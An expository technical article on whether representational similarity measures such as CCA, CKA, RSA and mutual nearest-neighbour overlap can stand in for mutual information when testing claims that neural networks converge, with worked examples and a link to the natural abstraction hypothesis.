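# Representational similarity measures as substitutes for shared information in claims that neural networks converge

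## Convergence claims and why shared information is rarely measured directly

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (or neurons), and each unit outputs one number per input, called its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector that stands for the input at that stage. To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs and stack each network's vectors into a matrix with one row per input. With 1,000 photographs and a layer of 512 units, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 512 columns. This matrix is the network's *representation* of those photographs.

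Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare a matrix of *n* examples by *p*₁ neurons with a matrix of the same *n* examples by *p*₂ neurons. Each row represents the same example in both matrices, but the fifth unit of one network, for instance, does not necessarily correspond to the fifth unit of the other. The two layers may also differ in width.

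A *convergence claim* is the claim that separately trained systems come to represent the same inputs in the same way, often increasingly so as they become more capable. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) studied an early form of this question in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starting weights, and all four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. That similar accuracy could come from the same internal features or from quite different ones that perform equally well. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few later studies in which more powerful models seemed to resemble one another more than weaker ones did. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's opening line about happy families. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024 extended the claim to networks trained on different kinds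 of data, such as images and text.

Claims that neural networks converge are naturally read as claims that the networks have picked up the same information about the world. Information theory has a standard measure of what two variables share, mutual information, but researchers who argue for convergence rarely report it. They usually report a similarity measure, a function that takes two representations of the same inputs and returns one score, computed from correlations, pairwise similarities or nearest neighbours. There are good reasons for this substitution, but it changes which claim the evidence supports.

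### Mutual information

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables *A* and *B* with discrete values, where *p(a,b)* is the probability that *A* = *a* and *B* = *b* together, the definition is

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. The quantity also equals *H(A)* + *H(B)* − *H(A,B)*, where the entropy *H* measures the uncertainty in a variable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniform choice among *n* possibilities has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits.

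We can calculate the mutual information (MI) between two units, one from each of two networks, by recording only whether each is on or off for the same eight photographs. In this example, each unit is on for four photographs, and the two agree on six (both on for three, both off for three) and disagree on two, once in each direction. Each of the two kinds of agreement contributes 3/8 × log₂(3/8 ÷ 1/4), about 0.22 bits, and each kind of disagreement contributes 1/8 × log₂(1/8 ÷ 1/4), which is −0.125 bits, for a total of about 0.19 bits. If the units agreed on all eight photographs, the MI would be 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if they disagreed on all eight, because MI depends only on how well one unit's state predicts the other's, and "on" in one network would then always mean "off" in the other.

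### What "shared abstraction" could mean

That indifference to labels and coordinates makes MI attractive to anyone who suspects that different minds arrive at the same concepts. Research on AI alignment has produced an information-theoretic version of this suspicion, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split it into three claims:

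- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only its angle of rotation.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: learning systems of many different designs arrive at nearly the same summaries and put them to use.

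Wentworth treated abstractability and human compatibility as empirical questions and convergence as closer to a mathematical one, and conceded that the tools for testing the hypothesis did not yet exist. Comparisons between neural networks bear mainly on convergence, because two vision models could agree perfectly on summaries that no human has ever used.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later formalized the idea in *Natural Latents*. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models make identical predictions about two observable parts of it, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but each explains those observations with its own hidden variables, or latents. Whether Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, depends on two conditions.

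*Mediation* requires that *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent given the latent, so that the latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls because one roll doesn't help someone who already knows the bias predict the next. *Redundancy* requires that each part alone be enough to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a picture, which one can tell from any one of several small patches. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is the standard example, since any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same reading, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is fixed.

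Their central theorem is that a mediator always determines a redundant variable. Both parts of the world contain the redundant variable, and the mediator carries everything the parts share, so it must carry that variable too. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, if every mediator Bob could choose determines Alice's latent, then her latent must be redundant. Bob could choose *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, so each alone must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

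The theorem allows for error, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, takes the median result, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the median of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits.

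For discrete latents, this kind of guarantee can be stated in terms of MI. Bob's latent determines Alice's exactly when the MI between them equals the entropy of Alice's, which means that Bob's latent contains all the information in hers. The post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem in this way, with the mediator as the variable that holds essentially all the information two parts of the data share. A *shared abstraction*, then, is a summary of the world that two systems both encode and use, possibly in different coordinates.

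This definition is difficult to apply to trained networks. Some environments have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions and that Bob's latents explain every interaction between the two observables, but trained networks need not meet these assumptions. Even when they do, the theorem guarantees only that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and that function might be extremely complicated. As evidence that real networks converge, Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of merging networks and the 2024 work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. That work relies on a similarity score, which is not the quantity the theory uses to define a shared abstraction.

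The *convergent abstraction hypothesis* is a more modest proposal, based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have similar bodies, although their ancestors looked nothing alike, because they all had to move fast through water. Under this hypothesis, learning systems similarly arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar data and similar pressures, especially pressure to compress. Those abstractions may then depend on the learner as much as on the world. A shark's shape, for example, depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same seas without one, look quite different.

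Image classifiers can agree with people on ordinary photographs but not on slightly altered ones. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs much as people do, but a change too faint for people to notice can make it confidently label an apple a toaster. Classifiers that receive each image at several resolutions at once also match people on ordinary photographs, but they resist such changes far better. The changes that do fool them tend to make sense to people, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur.

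The natural and the convergent hypotheses both predict that two networks of similar design, trained on similar photographs, will agree, so a high similarity score between them cannot show which hypothesis is right. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it held across different architectures, kinds of data and training objectives, or if it persisted despite a deliberate attempt to break it.

### Why MI between whole representations fails as a test

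The mutual information between two networks' representations is always high, so the obvious experiment of computing it can't show whether the networks have converged.

If two networks each assign a different vector to each of 1,024 equally likely inputs, however slight the differences, then a vector in network A identifies the input, and the input determines the vector in network B. Only 1,024 pairs of vectors can occur, each with probability 1/1,024, and each individual vector also has probability 1/1,024. Every logarithm in the formula is therefore log₂ 1,024, and the MI is 10 bits. This result depends only on the networks keeping the inputs apart, so the MI is the same for two excellent classifiers as for an excellent classifier and a network with random weights. Shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that the vector for a dog is paired with the vector for a bridge, also leaves the MI at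 10 bits, because the pairing is still one-to-one.

Real networks mostly give different inputs different activations. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, consider deterministic networks, in which the input fixes every activation. If the activation function is strictly increasing, as the common tanh and sigmoid functions are, then for almost every setting of the weights each layer maps a dataset of *n* inputs one-to-one, so the MI between input and layer is log *n* regardless of what the network has learned. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) states that this holds even for a layer of one neuron. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, can merge inputs, though a wide layer will seldom give two different photographs exactly the same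 vector.

With continuous inputs, the MI becomes infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a deterministic layer can encode all of them in arbitrarily small differences in its activations. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy cite a theorem that the MI between the input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost all weights when the input has a well-behaved density and the activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing. The MI between two networks is also infinite when each is an invertible map of the same continuous input.

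*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) re-examined a well-known result in which the mutual information (MI) between a small tanh network's inputs and its hidden layers fell during training, as if the network were discarding irrelevant detail. The earlier experimenters had sorted each unit's activation into bins and computed the MI from the bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues used smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged on about 8.3 nats, the natural logarithm of the number of inputs in the dataset (2¹²). The true MI had stayed constant. The binned estimate had fallen because training drew the activations for inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them landed in the same bins.

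The experimenters had measured clustering and called it information. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes more generally that mutual information estimates in deterministic networks often reflect geometry and depend on the choice of estimator. This matters for convergence claims because a researcher who reports an "information" score for two ordinary networks may well be unintentionally reporting their geometric similarity.

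A second objection would apply even if MI were finite and known exactly. MI does not change under any invertible transformation, so it ignores how a representation arranges its information. For example, photographs encrypted with the same key still have maximal MI with the originals, but a network would have almost no chance of classifying them correctly, because images of the same animal no longer have anything visibly in common. Much of what a network's early layers do is rearrange information that is already present into a form that later layers can use, and MI does not measure this change.

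Mutual information is also hard to estimate. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) and *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) both explain that the number of samples needed typically grows exponentially with the dimension. Any lower bound that makes no assumptions about the distribution can certify only on the order of log *N* from *N* samples.

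Kornblith and colleagues dismissed mutual information (MI) as "not useful" for comparing representations in a short paragraph of the paper that made centered kernel alignment (CKA) a standard similarity measure. Their reasons were that the MI between two deterministic functions of the same input cannot exceed the MI between either one and the input, and that the MI between any two layers of a fully invertible network equals the entropy of the input.

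The inequality alone proves little, since many useful quantities have upper bounds. The argument also depends on the fact about invertible networks and the results on ordinary deterministic ones. Together, these show that nearly every pair of representations reaches the bound, so mutual information cannot distinguish good matches from bad. Read this way, the objection is sound for exact mutual information between noiseless representations, but it does not rule out information-theoretic comparison in general.

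### Two attempts to match networks by mutual information

Li and colleagues had already used mutual information (MI) between single neurons in 2015. Their four networks were based on the image classifier AlexNet, and they recorded every unit's activations on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair of networks, they computed the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the same layer of the other. They then matched units in two ways. The first matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, so several units could share a match. The second matched units one-to-one, using an algorithm to find the assignment with the highest total correlation.

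Many units had a near-perfect counterpart. In the first convolutional layer, conv1, the best pairs had correlations close to 1, but the worst had correlations of about 0.3, and Li and colleagues concluded that some features arise in one network and not in another. Average agreement was highest in conv1 and lowest in conv4. Requiring every unit to have a unique partner often made the weaker matches much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that this could happen if, for example, one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, so the sixth is matched with an almost unrelated unit. They also found that groups of units in different networks can span the same low-dimensional space even when the individual units differ.

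Correlation can miss some forms of dependence, so they repeated the matching with estimated mutual information. The results were qualitatively the same, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 did not change. They took this as a sign that correlation is adequate.

The conclusion is reasonable for individual neurons in that layer, but the check was easy to pass. The eight best pairs have correlations near 1, and variables that closely correlated will have high MI under any sensible estimate. A harder check would examine pairs in the middle of the range, where correlation could miss a nonlinear relation. The result also does not carry over to whole layers. Many images produce almost the same value in a single unit, so a coarse estimate of its MI with another unit stays well below the ceiling. A layer's full vector is nearly unique to each image, which pushes the same kind of estimate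 toward the ceiling.

A small team at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, ran into this problem while working on a prompt from Wentworth. They wanted to define what it means for two networks to do the same thing internally. They first thought they could just measure mutual information, because an invertible function between two networks would make their mutual information equal to their total information. They soon decided that this either made no sense or would require training several billion networks on several trillion tasks.

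They resorted to comparing layers in tiny networks with five-bit inputs. Some networks learned a simple function that returned the first bit, while others learned a complex one that returned an arbitrary but fixed bit for each input. The team treated two activation vectors as equal when they differed by less than about 10⁻⁵ per entry, and scored each pair of layers by the ratio of their MI to their joint entropy. A ratio of 1 means each layer's state determines the other's. To compare two whole networks, they averaged this ratio over all pairs of layers.

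The complex networks seemed to share slightly more information in their final layers, but the graphs were noisy. The team regarded the experiment as weak evidence about their theory and stronger evidence that they had designed it badly. A network also did not get the maximum score when compared with itself, because the average included pairs of different layers. Five bits allow only 32 inputs, so no MI in the experiment could exceed 5 bits, and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, all but nearly identical vectors counted as distinct. Any remaining variation in MI could depend on that tolerance. One team member later wrote that they had not understood the set-up well enough to separate the effect of such details from evidence about the theory.

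### How information becomes finite again

MI collapses to log *n* or infinity only under perfect precision. Limiting precision lowers it and lets it differ between networks. Goldfeld and colleagues did this by adding a little Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit. The MI between input and layer then roughly equals the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable despite the noise.

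Adding noise need not make the network less accurate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the ordinary network made 50 validation errors on average. Networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 also averaged 50, and those with 0.1 averaged 51, but those with 0.5 averaged about 2,200. Goldfeld and colleagues compared the cosine similarities of the networks' activations to confirm that the noisy networks had learned similar representations to the ordinary one, so even this study relied partly on a geometric score. Estimation also took a lot of computation. They needed four billion samples, according to their theorem, to get within a tenth of the range they were plotting, but used four million after checking that more made no difference.

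Noise also makes MI depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten while leaving the noise unchanged makes more inputs distinguishable, so the MI rises although the network has learned nothing new. Binning has the same effect, with bin width in place of noise size. The finite value is informative because it depends on how far apart the representation places inputs, but that dependence removes the invariance to coordinates that made MI appealing. If the researcher chose the noise level, that choice partly determines the result.

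This complaint loses most of its force when the noise belongs to the system. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, studied networks of this kind, chiefly variational autoencoders, which learn to encode each input as a probability distribution and pass on a random draw from it. Two inputs whose distributions overlap are partly indistinguishable to the rest of the network. If *U* and *V* are draws from two such networks for the same input, their MI is finite, and one can turn it into a score by comparing it with what each network shares with itself:

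$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}}.$$

Here *U′* is a second, independent draw from the first network for the same input, and *V′* is the equivalent draw from the second network. Two identical networks score 1. The layers can differ in width, and a network can be compared with a set of human labels in the same way.

Murphy and colleagues found that whole latent spaces carried consistent information across repeated training runs, on several datasets and with several training methods. They also found that particular fragments of information recurred in the individual dimensions of separately trained models. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing convergence by measuring shared information directly, but it covers a narrow class of systems. The calculation requires knowing the distribution that the network assigns to each input, and the fast version of the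 method suits representations that transmit only a few bits. The layers of a standard image classifier or language model don't provide such distributions, so researchers who want them have to add noise by hand, which raises the difficulty just described.

Another approach is to restrict the predictors instead of changing the signal. *Usable information* is the information about a target that a restricted family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract from a representation. It is low for the encrypted photographs, even though their MI with the originals is maximal. The drawback is that one must again make a choice, in this case which predictors to allow.

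Kornblith and colleagues call measuring the similarity between representations an "ill-defined problem" because it is not clear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture. Two networks' representations can be the same in at least three senses. They may hold the same information, so that either representation determines the other. They may arrange it in the same way, with the same inputs close together and the same ones far apart. Or the networks may use it in the same way, so that later computation in both depends on the same distinctions. Suppose two networks trained on simulated gases both encode the temperature. One encodes it along a single direction that its later layers read, while the other spreads it over many units in a form that its later layers do not use. A test for shared information would count this as a match. A comparison of distances between inputs might or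 might not, depending on how much else the layers encode. Wentworth's version of convergence requires systems to learn *and use* the same summaries, so testing for it would require examining what the later layers do.

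## What CCA, CKA and nearest-neighbour measures compute

Similarity measures differ mainly in which changes to a representation affect their scores. A measure is *invariant* to a change that leaves its score the same. Mutual information (MI) is invariant to every invertible change, which is why it reaches its ceiling on ordinary networks. The measures that researchers usually substitute for MI are invariant to fewer changes.

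Below, *X* (*n* × *p*₁) and *Y* (*n* × *p*₂) are two networks' representations of the same *n* inputs, with *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂. Both matrices are *centred*, meaning each unit's average has been subtracted from its column.

An *invertible linear map* replaces *X* with *XA*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. Each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the old activations can be recovered. An *orthogonal* map is a special case that only rotates or reflects the cloud of points, preserving all distances between inputs. Reordering the units is an orthogonal map. *Isotropic scaling* multiplies every activation by the same positive number.

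Whether a measure should ignore all invertible linear maps is disputed. One argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo them. If that layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, then changing *X* to *XA* and *W* to *A*⁻¹*W* leaves the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such maps affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance). A measure that ignores these differences in variance gives the same score whether two networks match only in their largest components or only in their smallest. Kornblith and colleagues therefore want invariance to orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling but not to linear maps in general.

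The first argument concerns what later layers could compute from a representation, and the second concerns what training tends to produce. Neither shows that a network relies more on its high-variance directions than on its low-variance ones, which is what one would want to know about a shared abstraction.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in *X* and a weighted sum of the units in *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is *ρ*₁. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same network, and continues until it has *p*₁ correlations:

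$$\rho_i=\max_{w_X^i,\,w_Y^i}\operatorname{corr}(Xw_X^i,\;Yw_Y^i).$$

Suppose one network has two independent units of equal variance, *a* and *b*, and the other has units that compute *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Each unit's correlation with each unit in the other network is about 0.71 in absolute value, but both canonical correlations are 1.

There is no need to search for the weights. One finds an orthonormal basis *Q*ₓ for the columns of *X* and another, *Q*ᵧ, for the columns of *Y*, and the canonical correlations are the singular values of *Q*ᵧᵀ*Q*ₓ. Researchers then report either the mean correlation or the mean squared correlation:

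$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i,\qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\top}Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p_1},$$

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CCA has the closest link to MI. If the two representations are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their units follows a bell curve, the canonical correlations determine the MI exactly:

$$I(X;Y)=-\tfrac12\sum_i\ln(1-\rho_i^2)\ \text{nats}.$$

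The formula is a simple sum because, in the Gaussian case, each canonical pair is independent of the others.

The mean canonical correlation does not determine the MI between Gaussian representations. Canonical correlations of 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.5 and give an MI of about 0.29 nats. Correlations of 0.99 and 0.01 have the same mean but give about 1.96 nats, nearly seven times as much. For a given mean, the MI is lowest when all the correlations are equal, but it has no upper limit, because a single correlation close to 1 can make it arbitrarily large.

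The mean square does somewhat better when every correlation is small, because −ln(1 − *ρ*²) is then close to *ρ*² and the MI is close to half the sum of the squares. This approximation gives 0.25 nats for the pair (0.5, 0.5), where the true value is 0.29, but it gives 0.49 nats for (0.99, 0.01), a quarter of the true value.

Real activations are often far from Gaussian. For example, a ReLU unit may output exactly zero for half its inputs. Without the Gaussian assumption, two representations can be related even when all their canonical correlations are zero. If a unit in one network has activation *x*, distributed symmetrically around zero, and a unit in the other computes *x*², the first unit completely determines the second, but their correlation is zero.

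Two variants of CCA try to stop directions of negligible variance from counting as much as large ones. *Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA) first reduces each representation to the principal components that together explain a fixed share of its variance, usually 99%, and then applies CCA to what remains. *Projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

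$$\rho_{\text{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert.$$

Here *hᵢ* = *Xwᵢ* is the *i*th canonical variable and *xⱼ* is the column of activations for unit *j*. A direction gets more weight if many of the first network's units have a strong component along it. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and correlations turns PWCCA into the *R*² of a linear regression, which is the share of the variance in *X* that a linear function of *Y* can explain.

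Both variants lose some of CCA's invariance. A linear map can change which components SVCCA keeps. PWCCA's weights depend on individual units, so even a rotation of *X* can change its score.

### Why linear invariance fails for wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure invariant to invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Their Theorem 1 takes two representations, *X* and *Y*, of *n* inputs by *p* units, both of rank *n*. If a measure *s* is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument, then *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*Y*, *Z*) for any third representation *Z*.

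This is because, when the rank equals the number of inputs, some weighted sum of the units in *X* will produce any list of *n* numbers, including each column of *Y*. Kornblith and colleagues turn this into a proof by adding rows to *X* until it becomes an invertible *p* × *p* matrix *X′*, doing the same to *Y*, and setting *A* = *X′*⁻¹*Y′*. This *A* is invertible and *XA* = *Y*, so the measure must treat *X* and *Y* as the same representation.

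Centring removes one dimension, so all the canonical correlations between two centred, full-rank representations of *n* inputs reach 1 when both have *n* − 1 units. A trained network and a random one then get identical scores. Mutual information reaches its maximum with even fewer units, since the vectors need only be distinct, not linearly independent.

For two unrelated random representations, the expected value of *R*²_CCA is *p*₂/(*n* − 1), which rises gradually with the number of units, *p*₂. Two layers of 512 random units compared on 1,000 photographs would therefore score about 0.51 by chance. Using more inputs lowers the chance score, but some convolutional networks have layers with more units than their training set has examples.

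### Comparing pairwise similarities

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this limit by comparing inputs with one another inside each network before it compares the networks. The matrix *XX*ᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors, a simple measure of their similarity. *YY*ᵀ holds the same for the other network. Both are *n* × *n* however wide the layers are, and linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between them when each is read as one long vector:

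$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The second form shows that comparing similarities between inputs is equivalent to summing the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other.

CKA and CCA turn out to be close relatives. Let *uₓⁱ* be the *i*th principal direction of *X* across the inputs and *λₓⁱ* the variance it carries, up to a constant factor. Then

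$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2,\qquad
\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

CCA weights all directions equally, while CKA weights each pair of directions, one from each network, by the product of their variances. In CKA, a shared direction with ten times the variance of another in both networks therefore counts a hundred times as much.

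The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, an older statistic called the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which its inventors designed to test whether two variables are independent. HSIC allows other measures of similarity between inputs, known as kernels:

$$\text{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),$$

where *K* and *L* contain the two networks' pairwise similarities and *H* is the matrix that does the centring. To get CKA for any kernel, one divides the HSIC between the two networks by the geometric mean of each network's HSIC with itself. The usual alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the distance between two inputs. The bandwidth *σ* determines how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance, which keeps the score invariant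 to isotropic scaling.

HSIC has a limited connection to MI. If the kernel is *universal*, meaning it can approximate any continuous function, a population HSIC of zero implies that the two variables are independent, and so that their MI is zero. The RBF kernel is universal on bounded data, so HSIC with this kernel would detect the relation between *x* and *x*², which linear CKA misses.

Above zero, HSIC and MI can differ, and Kornblith and colleagues state that HSIC does not estimate MI. Both compare the joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent, but MI uses a logarithmic ratio and HSIC uses the difference between average kernel values. Stretching one variable while holding the kernel bandwidth fixed therefore changes HSIC but not MI. The guarantee that the two measures agree at zero is of little use for convergence claims, because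 the representations of two networks that process the same photographs are almost never independent.

Neuroscientists were comparing pairwise similarities long before CKA became popular, under the name *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). For each system, they compute a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs, such as the Euclidean distance between the inputs' activation vectors, and list the results. The RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' lists, traditionally Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities.

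RSA has no general formula linking it to MI either, but it is related to CKA. For jointly Gaussian representations, the Pearson correlation between squared Euclidean distances equals linear CKA in the limit of many inputs, because the covariance between the two squared distances is proportional to ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖²_F. The equality breaks with rank correlations, other distances or non-Gaussian data.

Pairwise similarity scores are hard to combine into a claim about many networks. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) that existing measures based on CCA, CKA and RSA violate the triangle inequality, so two networks can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose network A has one feature, network B has a different and independent feature, and network C has both, all with equal variance. Linear CKA is 0.71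 between A and C and between B and C, but 0 between A and B. Networks that all resemble some large model therefore need not resemble one another, so their similarity to that model is not enough to show that all networks are converging on a single representation.

Reporting angles can fix this. Williams and colleagues show that the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation is a true distance, provided the networks' representations have the same width. They also describe a family of distances that equalise the variances of different directions to varying degrees, ranging continuously from invariance under rotations to invariance under all linear maps.

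### Nearest neighbours

Mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual *k*-NN) keeps even less of the geometry. For each input, one finds the *k* inputs closest to it in each representation and counts how many appear in both sets. The score is the average share:

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k},$$

where *N*ₖˣ(*i*) is the set of neighbours of input *i* in *X*. If *k* is 10 and a photograph of a dog has four of its ten neighbours in common, it contributes 0.4. The order of the neighbours within each set doesn't matter, nor do the distances to them, nor does anything about the inputs outside the two sets. Unrelated representations score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average. The 2024 work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis relied on mutual *k*-NN and also used CKNNA, a variant of CKA that looks only at near neighbours.

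No formula converts mutual *k*-NN into MI. The nearest thing to a link comes from research on *information imbalance*, a related statistic that Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*. To compute it from space A to space B, one takes each point's nearest neighbour in A, finds that neighbour's rank by distance in B, and averages:

$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\,\langle r^B\mid r^A=1\rangle.$$

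With 1,000 points, an average rank of 50 gives an imbalance of 0.1. The imbalance is near 0 when neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and near 1 when A does not help predict B.

The imbalance is asymmetric, unlike an overlap score. Glielmo and colleagues tested it on points with three Gaussian coordinates, one of which varied a tenth as much as the others. By this measure, the full space was equivalent to the two coordinates that varied more, while a single one of these was contained in the full space but did not contain it. Mutual *k*-NN is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish a representation that contains another from one that partly overlaps with it.

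Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, examine a bound from earlier work that connects the imbalance to information theory:

$$\Delta(x\to y)\gtrsim 2\,e^{-D-1}.$$

*D* measures how much the distribution of distances in *y* changes when restricted to pairs of inputs that are extremely close in *x*. It is a limiting form of *restricted mutual information*, a term from the earlier work, and it concerns distances between inputs rather than the representations themselves.

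Umar and colleagues calculated *D* for some Gaussian cases. For two single variables with correlation *ρ*,

$$D=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)-\tfrac12\rho^2.$$

The first term is the Gaussian MI, so in this case *D* is the MI minus *ρ*²/2. The other example, a *d*-dimensional signal with added Gaussian noise, has the same structure. The bound is close to the true value when the variables are strongly related. For independent variables, the lower bound on the imbalance is only about 0.74, while the true value is 1.

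The bound implies that *D* is at least about 2 nats when the imbalance is 0.1. A low imbalance is therefore evidence of shared information about distances, though a high one does not show that such information is absent.

None of this applies to mutual *k*-NN, because two sets of neighbours may not overlap at all even when the first neighbour in one representation ranks near the top in the other. Suppose the inputs fall into tight groups of three, and each input's nearest neighbour in one representation is its second nearest in the other. With 1,000 inputs, the imbalance is about 0.004, which is almost perfect, but mutual *k*-NN with *k* = 1 is zero.

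Neighbour graphs can be used to estimate information, but the method differs from mutual *k*-NN. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) replaces each coordinate with its rank and estimates a variant of MI from the entropy of the ranked data. It uses the lengths of the links in a single graph over all the variables together, whereas mutual *k*-NN builds a separate graph for each network and discards the lengths.

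The table lists which changes leave each measure's score the same. RSA, mutual *k*-NN and information imbalance are assumed to use Euclidean distances.

| Measure | Any invertible linear map | Rotation or reflection | Isotropic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | Yes, and any other invertible map | Yes | Yes |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Only if it keeps the same subspace | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | No | No | Yes |
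| Linear regression *R*² | Only for the predicting network | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes |
| RBF CKA | No | Yes | Yes, if the bandwidth follows the distances |
| RSA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual *k*-NN | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information imbalance | No | Yes | Yes |

### Two examples in which the scores reverse

Two artificial cases show how large these differences can be. Both use Gaussian features and assume unlimited inputs, so sampling error affects only the neighbour scores.

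In the *rescaling example*, a representation has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1. The second representation is a copy in which one feature has been multiplied by 100. Nothing has been lost, since dividing by 100 restores the original, and every canonical correlation is 1. For linear CKA, the covariance between the two versions of the enlarged feature is 100 and the covariance for each of the other 99 is 1, so

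$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^4+99}}\approx0.10.$$

In the *shared-feature example*, each representation again has 100 independent features. One of them, with a standard deviation of 10, is common to both. The other 99 have a variance of 1 and are private to each network. Only one canonical correlation in a hundred is above zero, so the mean is 0.01. But the shared feature has a variance of 100, and

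$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+99}\approx0.99.$$

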